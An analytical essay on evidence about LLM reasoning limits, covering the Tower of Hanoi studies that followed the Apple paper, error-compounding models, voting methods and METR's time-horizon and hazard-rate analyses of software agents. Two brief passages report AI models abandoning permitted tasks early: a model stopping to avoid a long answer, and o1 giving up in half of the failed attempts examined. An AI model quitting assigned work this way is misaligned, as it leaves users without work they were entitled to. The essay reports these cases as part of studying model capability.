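*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) reported how reasoning models handled four puzzles as the puzzles grew. The models included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now outdated. The puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, swapping two rows of checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks. The models could not run programs, so they had to write out every move. The researchers analysed 25 attempts at each size, allowed most models up to 64,000 tokens, and checked each move with a simulator. They counted a Tower of Hanoi solution as correct even if it was longer than necessary.

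Claude nearly always solved the puzzle with five discs. The models began to fail at seven or eight, and their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger puzzles. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. With ten, it came within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 moves. Claude sometimes made its first mistake earlier with twelve discs than with ten.

The models also wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles got harder, until the puzzles neared the size at which the models began to fail. Their reasoning then became shorter, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but acknowledged that their puzzles covered only a narrow part of reasoning.

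They also gave the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, which made little difference. Critics suggested the models already knew it, so the researchers repeated the test with the checkers puzzle and got a similar result. But the checkers algorithm was a search procedure, which tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends. It did not specify which move to make next, so the second test is weak evidence that models can't follow prescribed steps.

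### Did the models run out of room?

The most widely shared reply was Lawsen's (2025) *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Marcus reported in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that the comment contained mathematical errors and that its creator acknowledged it had begun as a joke. In a corrected version, Lawsen admitted wrongly assuming that models would write out the whole list of moves again at every step. The comment's origin is a good reason to check its claims, but some of them are correct.

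One claim was that the models had too little room for their answers. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 discs and about 82,000 for 13, which is over the limit of 64,000. The Apple group later dropped puzzles with more than 12 discs. But a solution for eight discs needs only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit does not explain the failures with eight discs.

Lawsen suggested that models also stop early by choice, citing a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Someone who declines a tedious task hasn't shown that they can't do it. But stopping early is different from making a wrong move at step 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports no truncated answers when models had to give the full solution at once, though a model that expected a very long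 list might still have written it carelessly.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, shortened each answer by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more discs, so long answers were not the only problem. But the full solution required the same total number of moves, and a mistake at any stage still ruined it.

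Lawsen's criticism of the river puzzle was stronger. In that puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The Apple group had used a three-person boat for six or more pairs, which makes the puzzle impossible. They withdrew those versions but pointed out that the models had already failed the three-pair version, which takes only 11 moves.

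Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. It reliably moved 100 pairs in a four-person boat. The method is simple, since two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and the solver can repeat this until everyone is across. But it takes 197 crossings, so a long solution alone does not make the model fail. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat, a smaller puzzle with very few workable solutions.

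Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints all 32,767 moves of the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This accuracy shows that the models could produce the general method, but the program appears in many textbooks, so they may have remembered it. A program for an unfamiliar variant of the puzzle would be better evidence that they understood the method.

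### How small errors add up

A solver that rarely makes mistakes can still fail often on a long puzzle. If each move is correct with probability *p*, errors are independent and any error ruins the solution, the chance of success is *p* multiplied by itself once for every move:

P(success) = *p*^(2^N − 1)

| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
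| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete a five-disc puzzle 73% of the time, but an eight-disc puzzle only 8% of the time. On a graph, this would look like a sudden collapse, even though the solver's accuracy per move hadn't changed. Its first mistake in a large puzzle would also usually come long before the end, typically within the first 100 moves or so. A steep fall and early mistakes are therefore weak evidence that a model's reasoning has broken down.

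But a constant error rate doesn't fit all of Apple's results. If Claude's near-perfect performance with five discs means it solved 95% of those puzzles, then at the same error rate per move it should have solved about 66% of the puzzles with eight discs. It solved almost none. Its accuracy on each move must have fallen as the puzzles grew, perhaps because it lost track of the discs, stopped working carefully or was misled by its earlier mistakes. The accumulation of rare slips also can't explain why models failed a river crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

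LLMs normally choose each token partly at random, which can cause slips. To rule out this source of error, Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token. It still failed with eight discs, which shows that random choice was not the main cause. But a model can also make mistakes without random choice, and those mistakes add up in the same way.

### The missing human comparison

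The Apple paper reports no human results. No published study seems to have given people the same task with seven or more discs. Psychologists often use the Tower of Hanoi, but usually with about three to five discs, which people can see and move.

Seeing the discs makes the puzzle much easier, because the pegs show the result of every move. The models had to track the position in text. A matched test would ask people to write out all 255 moves without discs, but would let them take notes, since the models could write out their reasoning. It would also give them enough time and a reason to finish.

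Without human data, it is hard to say how strongly a model's failure suggests that it can't reason. If people who understood the method were 99% accurate on each move, 92% of them would fail the eight-disc puzzle, which takes 255 moves. A model's failure would then have a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.1, which is almost no evidence. If they were 99.9% accurate, only 23% would fail and the ratio could be as high as 4.4. Most people would probably find it difficult to write out 255 moves, but that is a guess, because no one has measured their accuracy per move.

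### From reasoning to reliability

In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus defended his demand that AGI be more reliable than people, writing that "we have every right to expect machines to do things we can't". Calculators don't make arithmetic errors, and conventional programs have long solved the Tower of Hanoi perfectly. He concluded that nobody can trust LLMs to run algorithms as problems become larger and less familiar, and added that people shouldn't act as calculators either.

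Marcus's reply is a good reason not to use an unaided LLM as a calculator, but it concerns whether the models are reliable enough, while the Apple group had asked whether they could reason. Reliability and reasoning don't always go together. A pocket calculator is reliable without reasoning about anything, and a mathematician who reasons well can still copy a digit wrongly. Human error is relevant to whether a mistake shows an absence of reasoning, but it doesn't make an unreliable machine more useful.

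The same distinction affects whether models should be allowed to write programs. Marcus compared this to a student using software in an integration exam meant to test understanding. His objection is fair if the question is whether the model understands the puzzle, but a test of whether people can rely on the system should allow the tools it would have in practice. A skeptic who excludes programs to test reasoning can't then dismiss human errors on the grounds that machines ought to be reliable.

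Marcus sees the models' success with programs as support for his view that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic methods such as code. That may be the best design. If so, an LLM working alone has a limit that a system built around an LLM need not have.

Even if no LLM could ever write out thousands of moves correctly, LLMs might still be able to reason in a general way. Many people who would make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves can explain the method, see that a program would do the job better and write one. Reasoning also comes in degrees. People and models both rely on rules of thumb that have worked before, and it is more useful to ask how well those rules carry over to new problems. To establish a fundamental limitation, a skeptic would need a proof or a consistent trend across many tasks, and would have to explain why the limitation matters for work that models already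 do well, such as programming.

Marcus replied that the results on the four puzzles agree with dozens of earlier papers. But if most of the reported failures are slips in long calculations, all of them together provide little more evidence than any one of them.

### LeCun's argument

The AI researcher Yann LeCun drew a much broader conclusion from the way errors add up. LLMs are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it. In a 2023 debate, LeCun argued that such models are "doomed" because each token carries some risk of a mistake, so errors grow exponentially with the length of the text. More precisely, the chance of an error-free text shrinks exponentially with length, while the expected number of errors grows only in proportion to it.

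Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the assumptions behind this kind of argument. Accuracy has to be constant and independent from step to step, and the model must never correct itself. Under those assumptions, the number of steps that a model can complete with probability *s* is

H = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At a 50% success rate, a model with 99% accuracy per step can complete about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy can complete about 693. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the achievable task about ten times as long. The formula therefore sets no ceiling unless something prevents the error rate from falling further. LeCun's conclusion needs a separate argument that the rate can't fall far enough, and the exponential decline does not provide one.

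The decline also depends on mistakes being permanent. In ordinary writing, an author can correct a false statement in the next sentence. In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver can recover from any legal move, because every legal position still leads to the goal. Only an illegal move made the whole answer wrong in Apple's test. A reasoning model can also discard a faulty attempt before answering, although Shojaee and colleagues found that models often got stuck on an early wrong solution when the puzzle was hard.

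If a solver makes an error on 0.1% of moves but notices and repairs 90% of its errors, only 0.01% of moves are left wrong. Its chance of solving the puzzle with ten discs rises from 36% to 90%. The success rate still declines exponentially as the number of moves grows, though ten times more slowly, because a fixed share of errors goes uncorrected.

Models can do better with repeated checking. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model not trained to write out its reasoning, to solve the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each request gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for only the next move. The system repeated the request until one answer had come up three more times than any other. It threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, because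 those were more often wrong.

If a single answer is right with probability *p*, every wrong answer is the same and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, then

P(correct move) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With *p* at 99.9% and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong only about once in a billion moves. A run of a million moves would then succeed about 99.9% of the time, whereas a single model without voting would have almost no chance. Each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate by a factor of about 1,000, so the number of votes needed per move grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, and long tasks can remain feasible even though each step can go wrong.

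The formula assumes that errors are independent, which was not entirely true. One move took 18 rounds of voting before an answer won. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and ordinary software counted the votes. The result shows that LLM calls can carry out a very long procedure, but not that a model could plan one or keep track of it alone. It still undermines LeCun's conclusion, unless he would count voting as a different approach. People use similar safeguards when one accountant checks another's figures. Work that takes hours also often offers more chances to test and repair mistakes than a list of moves does.

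### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then presented one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Without written reasoning, most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made an error by the fifteenth turn in more than half of its runs.

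Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The largest models remained almost perfect when the history had no errors, but they made more new errors as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because models learn to continue text in the same pattern, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

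This is worse than LeCun's argument assumes, because the risk of error rises after the first mistake. Making the models larger did not fix this. But versions of Qwen3 that wrote out their reasoning on each turn did not show this effect, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. One possible reason is that further training had rewarded these models for correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that they worked out each turn afresh, since their written reasoning did not mention earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns also reduced the effect in models that did not write out their reasoning. Producing text one token at a time therefore does not make self-conditioning unavoidable.

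Sinha and colleagues say that people usually get better at a task with practice, but they tested no people and cite no data for this. Practice is also different from seeing a record of one's own mistakes. Psychologists have found that people often slow down after an error but don't always become more accurate. A fair comparison would test whether people's additions get worse when their running total includes false earlier entries in their own handwriting. Nobody seems to have done this. Carrying a wrong total forward would be a different effect, because the researchers scored each addition separately from the total it started with.

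### What newer models do

Later reasoning models can follow much longer procedures. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to sum many dictionary entries in a single reply, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy. If errors were independent, that would mean about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These figures don't show how many discs the models could handle in the Tower of Hanoi, because addition is easier to divide into separate parts than a puzzle where each move depends on the position left by the last one.

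In the most recent study of the puzzle, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on the Tower of Hanoi and eight other kinds of problem. They report that models did well on small problems but failed abruptly once the problems passed a certain size, and that longer reasoning did not reliably help. Newer models and more written reasoning had evidently not removed the pattern the Apple group found.

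Utsho and colleagues take an abrupt fall in accuracy as a sign that models use brittle rules of thumb, because they expect genuine reasoning to get worse gradually. Yet they also note that the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi should be roughly *p*, the accuracy per move, raised to the number of moves. That chance falls steeply as discs are added, even if *p* stays constant. They define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy drops fastest, and any declining curve has such a point. Measuring *p* at each size would separate the two explanations. If *p* stayed constant, the models would be following the procedure with occasional slips, and if it fell, something about the larger puzzles would be making each move harder for them.

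None of these six models is among the newest, and there seem to be no published results on how well the newest ones write out the moves unaided. Models could already solve the standard puzzle in 2025 when they were allowed to write a program.

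## Long software tasks: how success falls with length

Software work is a more realistic test of long tasks than writing out disc moves. METR has timed people on software tasks lasting from a second to more than a day, and given the same tasks to AI agents. An AI agent is an LLM that can act over many steps, for instance by running code and reading the results. Both people and agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but some analysts have found that people's success rate falls more slowly. A skeptic could conclude that agents lack something long tasks require, such as the ability to recover from mistakes.

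### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest asks which of four files probably contains a password. A middling one, which takes people about an hour, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another. The researchers had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Each agent attempted each task about eight times. The researchers then fitted a curve to each agent's results:

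P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)^*b*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *b* sets how steeply success falls. *T* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, which METR calls its 50% time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, in units of human time. Agents usually finish much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily mean the agent works for two hours.

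### How often people failed

People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the shortest tasks and 286 of 558 attempts at the rest. The success rate on the longest tasks was often below half. Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon of about 1.5 hours for people, using the same method as for the agents, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. If at least half of people fail a task, an agent's failure on it has a likelihood ratio of at most 2 as evidence that the agent lacks the relevant ability.

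The researchers consider 1.5 hours artificially low. Some people lacked the expertise a task required, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were interrupted or bored. The payment scheme also gave people a reason to guess quickly or quit, so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. People who had the right skills and kept trying must have failed less often, which would make an agent's failure more informative.

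But agents also give up. The researchers read 32 failed attempts by o1, a reasoning model from 2024, and attributed 16 to abandoning the task too early. They excluded failed human attempts when calculating task lengths, partly because many had causes that don't apply to models. Excluding failures caused by boredom or interruptions is reasonable, but anyone who excuses people for quitting should also ask why o1 quit.

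Estimating a task's length from only successful human attempts makes long tasks look shorter than they are. Someone who would have needed twelve hours but gives up after five is left out of the average, which then reflects only the faster people. This understates the time horizons of agents that solve such tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, estimates that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

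The test also favors the agents because the people METR hired were new to each project. Kwa and colleagues found that such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. A two-hour horizon therefore means two hours of a newcomer's work, which an experienced employee might finish in a few minutes.

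### Horizons so far

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated horizons of 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The plausible range for Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three months since 2024. These numbers are slightly out of date because METR corrected an error in its calculations in March 2026.

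METR has since estimated time horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. When it added the Mythos estimate to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. The human data are also sparsest at these lengths. In January, only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more had lengths based on timed human attempts, and the rest were estimated.

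Difficulty for an agent does not always rise evenly with the time a task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for agents as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising an agent's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

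*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

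### A constant chance of failure

A horizon is one point on a curve, and two systems with the same horizon can differ on longer tasks. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple rule for the whole curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time that a task requires. This chance of failing in the next stretch, given no failure so far, is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, success falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

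*S* = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came fairly close to the predicted third, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

Ord suggested that a long task may consist of many smaller ones, so that errors compound as in the Tower of Hanoi. But people's success fell more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which would imply a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord thought people might be better than AI at correcting earlier mistakes. He wrote that a real difference of this kind would suggest "a notable inefficiency in the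 current AI paradigm".

### A falling chance of failure

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a formula that lets the hazard rate change as a task goes on:

*S* = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*)

This is Ord's rule when *k* is 1. If *k* is below 1, the hazard rate falls over time, so the longer a person or model has worked without failing, the lower the chance of failing in the next minute. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Each time the elapsed time doubles, the hazard rate drops by about 35% with *k* at 0.37 and by about 24% with *k* at 0.6.

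Ord accepted the correction in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he treats about 0.6 as typical for agents. The table gives the formula's predictions for people and agents with equal 50% horizons.

| Task length | People (*k* = 0.37) | Agents (*k* = 0.6) | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth of the horizon | 73% | 82% | 92% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
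| Twice the horizon | 41% | 35% | 25% |
| Eight times the horizon | 22% | 9% | 0.4% |

Because of their low *k*, people do better on the long tasks but worse on the short ones. The size of the difference also depends on which estimate of *k* for agents is right. At 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range, agents would succeed on only about 1% of tasks eight times as long as their horizon.

The evidence for the formula is modest. It fitted better than METR's curve for seven models and worse for seven others. Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% one, as a system with a human-like *k* would. Ord was surprised that its estimated *k* was still close to that of other agents, and he suspects that the data for any single model are too noisy to explain this.

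### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

Both analyses use a curve across many tasks to infer what happens during a single task. Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a November preprint, that the curve cannot support this inference.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the tasks of every length are hard for an agent and half are easy. On the hard ones it has a constant hazard rate with a half-life of 30 minutes, and on the easy ones a constant hazard rate with a half-life of eight hours. Its success rate over all tasks is then

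*S* = ½ × 2^(−*t*/0.5) + ½ × 2^(−*t*/8)

with *t* in hours. This gives 50% at 1.5 hours and 18% at 12 hours, compared with 0.4% for a single constant hazard rate. The agent seems to become safer as it works, but its hazard rate never changes during any task. Nearly all the hard tasks have dropped out of the successes by 12 hours, and the easy ones remain.

Zhao proves that the problem is general. When METR's curve is no steeper than *b* = 1, a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates can reproduce it exactly, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazard rates. More data of the same kind would make the curve more precise but would not show which explanation is right. Statisticians have known about this problem since the 1970s, and Ord mentioned it in a 2025 footnote, so the objection does not depend on trusting Zhao's new preprint. Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the preprint's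 mathematical derivation before the author checked it.

METR's results show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### What repeated attempts suggest

Zhao's remedy is to measure how often an agent succeeds twice on the same task. With a constant hazard rate, doing a one-hour task twice carries the same total risk as doing a two-hour task once. If the hazard rate falls during a task, the second hour of a two-hour task is less risky than the first, so the agent should succeed once at two hours more often than it succeeds twice at one hour, and less often if the hazard rate rises. This comparison works even when some tasks are easy and others hard, provided the mixture is the same at every length.

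Zhao applied it to METR's published records of individual attempts, from an older and a newer set of tasks. In the main analyses, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard rate. For all five of the strongest models in the older set, the results counted against a constant or falling hazard rate, even when Zhao compared only attempts launched at different times. In the newer set, Zhao could make that stricter comparison for five strong models, and three gave the same result. When Zhao used only the newer tasks that people had been timed on, the results were inconclusive for all ten strong models.

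These results need assumptions that the data cannot confirm:

- Attempts at the same task must be independent. If two attempts share a technical fault, they will fail together more often, which looks like a rising hazard rate. Comparing attempts launched at different times reduces this problem but does not remove it.
- Long tasks must contain the same mixture of easy and hard ones as short tasks, and the choice of which tasks to repeat must not upset the mixture.
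- METR's formula must describe the success curve correctly.
- A two-hour task must behave like a one-hour task that continues for another hour.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. An eight-hour programming task may involve harder ideas from the start than a one-hour task. In that case, Zhao's results would mean that difficulty for agents grows faster than the time humans need, and would not show that agents get worse as they work. Zhao recommends testing agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several lengths. Until someone does this, the best direct evidence about what happens within a task comes from step-by-step experiments such as the running totals. In that experiment, earlier errors led to further errors in some models, but not in those that wrote out their reasoning.

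### Different people in one curve

Another problem with the human figure of 0.37 is that METR fits a separate curve to each agent but pools all the people, whose skills differ. Suppose, using the invented numbers above, that half the people have a half-life of 30 minutes and half have one of eight hours. Their combined success would be 50% at 1.5 hours and 18% at 12 hours, close to the real human results, even though nobody in the example recovers from a mistake. The weaker people fail nearly all the long tasks, so almost every success on those tasks comes from the stronger ones. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, before Hamilton had estimated *k*.

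Some of the reasons METR's participants failed could also lower *k*. Someone who lacks the necessary expertise may be as likely to fail a one-hour task as an eight-hour one, and someone may quit for better-paid work whatever the task's length. Failures that do not depend on length flatten the curve, which lowers *k*. If people quit mainly on the longest tasks, however, that would raise *k*.

Having people repeat the same task would not help, because someone who has solved a programming problem will remember the solution. Researchers could instead give each person many tasks, leaving out those that require expertise the person lacks, and fit a separate curve for each person. They would also need to pay people to keep going. If those curves still fell more slowly than the agents' curves on the same tasks, skill differences could no longer explain the contrast. The difference between 0.37 and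 0.6 accurately describes METR's results, but it is weak evidence that people recover from mistakes and agents do not.

### Extra time on one problem

In 2024, METR tested human experts and AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research problems, such as making a training program run faster. It varied the time allowed on each problem, which avoids comparing short tasks with long ones. Agents scored higher when both had two hours, but people gained more from additional time and narrowly overtook the agents at eight hours. This suggested that agents soon ran out of useful things to try.

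The 2024 agents are long out of date. METR now uses the RE-Bench problems in its horizon tests, and Kwa and colleagues count an agent as successful if it reaches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on the problem. That standard may be somewhat high, because those people could use AI tools. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview have horizons well above eight hours, so METR's curve predicts that they succeed on more than half of eight-hour tasks.

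This supersedes the older result about who is ahead at eight hours, at least for tasks of this general kind. It doesn't show whether people still gain more from each extra hour, because a horizon depends on how hard a task is, not on how long the agent worked. To measure that, researchers would need to give current agents and people several time budgets on the same problems, as RE-Bench did.

Agents have become less prone to repeating failed actions, which should help them use extra time. Kwa and colleagues attributed 12 of 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 to repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, although o1's failures came from harder tasks.

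### Does a faster decline imply a ceiling?

Hamilton found no relation between a model's size and its *k*, and thought that training would have to teach models to reduce their hazard rate during a task. If the difference in *k* is real and permanent, a skeptic could reasonably call it a lasting weakness, but it would not limit the length of task that agents can manage, because *T* can still grow.

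With equal horizons, people succeed on 22% of tasks eight times as long as the horizon, and agents on 9%. Agents would match people at that length if their horizon were about 2.2 times the human one. If their horizon doubled every four months, that would take less than five months. If it were ten times the human horizon, people would be ahead only on tasks more than about 400 times as long as the human horizon, where both would succeed less than 0.2% of the time. The formula always gives people an advantage on sufficiently long tasks, but as the agents' horizon grows, that advantage soon has no practical importance.

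Reliability is a more serious limit. With *k* at 0.6, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute. Ord says METR's formula implies a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, and the data are not enough to determine which formula is right. But people with the same 16-hour horizon and a *k* of 0.37 would have an even shorter 99% horizon. These figures are extrapolated far beyond the range where either formula has much support, so they do not show that agents are less reliable than people on short tasks.

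Longer horizons refute any claim that current methods could not pass a level agents have already passed on such tasks, but they cannot show that the growth will continue or extend to other kinds of work. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, though their performance on those tasks was improving at a similar rate. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, researchers judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

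The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents' horizon on OpenAI's own research work, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. If he is right, those extrapolations exaggerate how quickly agents are becoming useful for real research. But the horizon still grew, and the evidence for a ceiling would be stronger if horizons on work that requires judgment stopped rising while developers were training models for that work.
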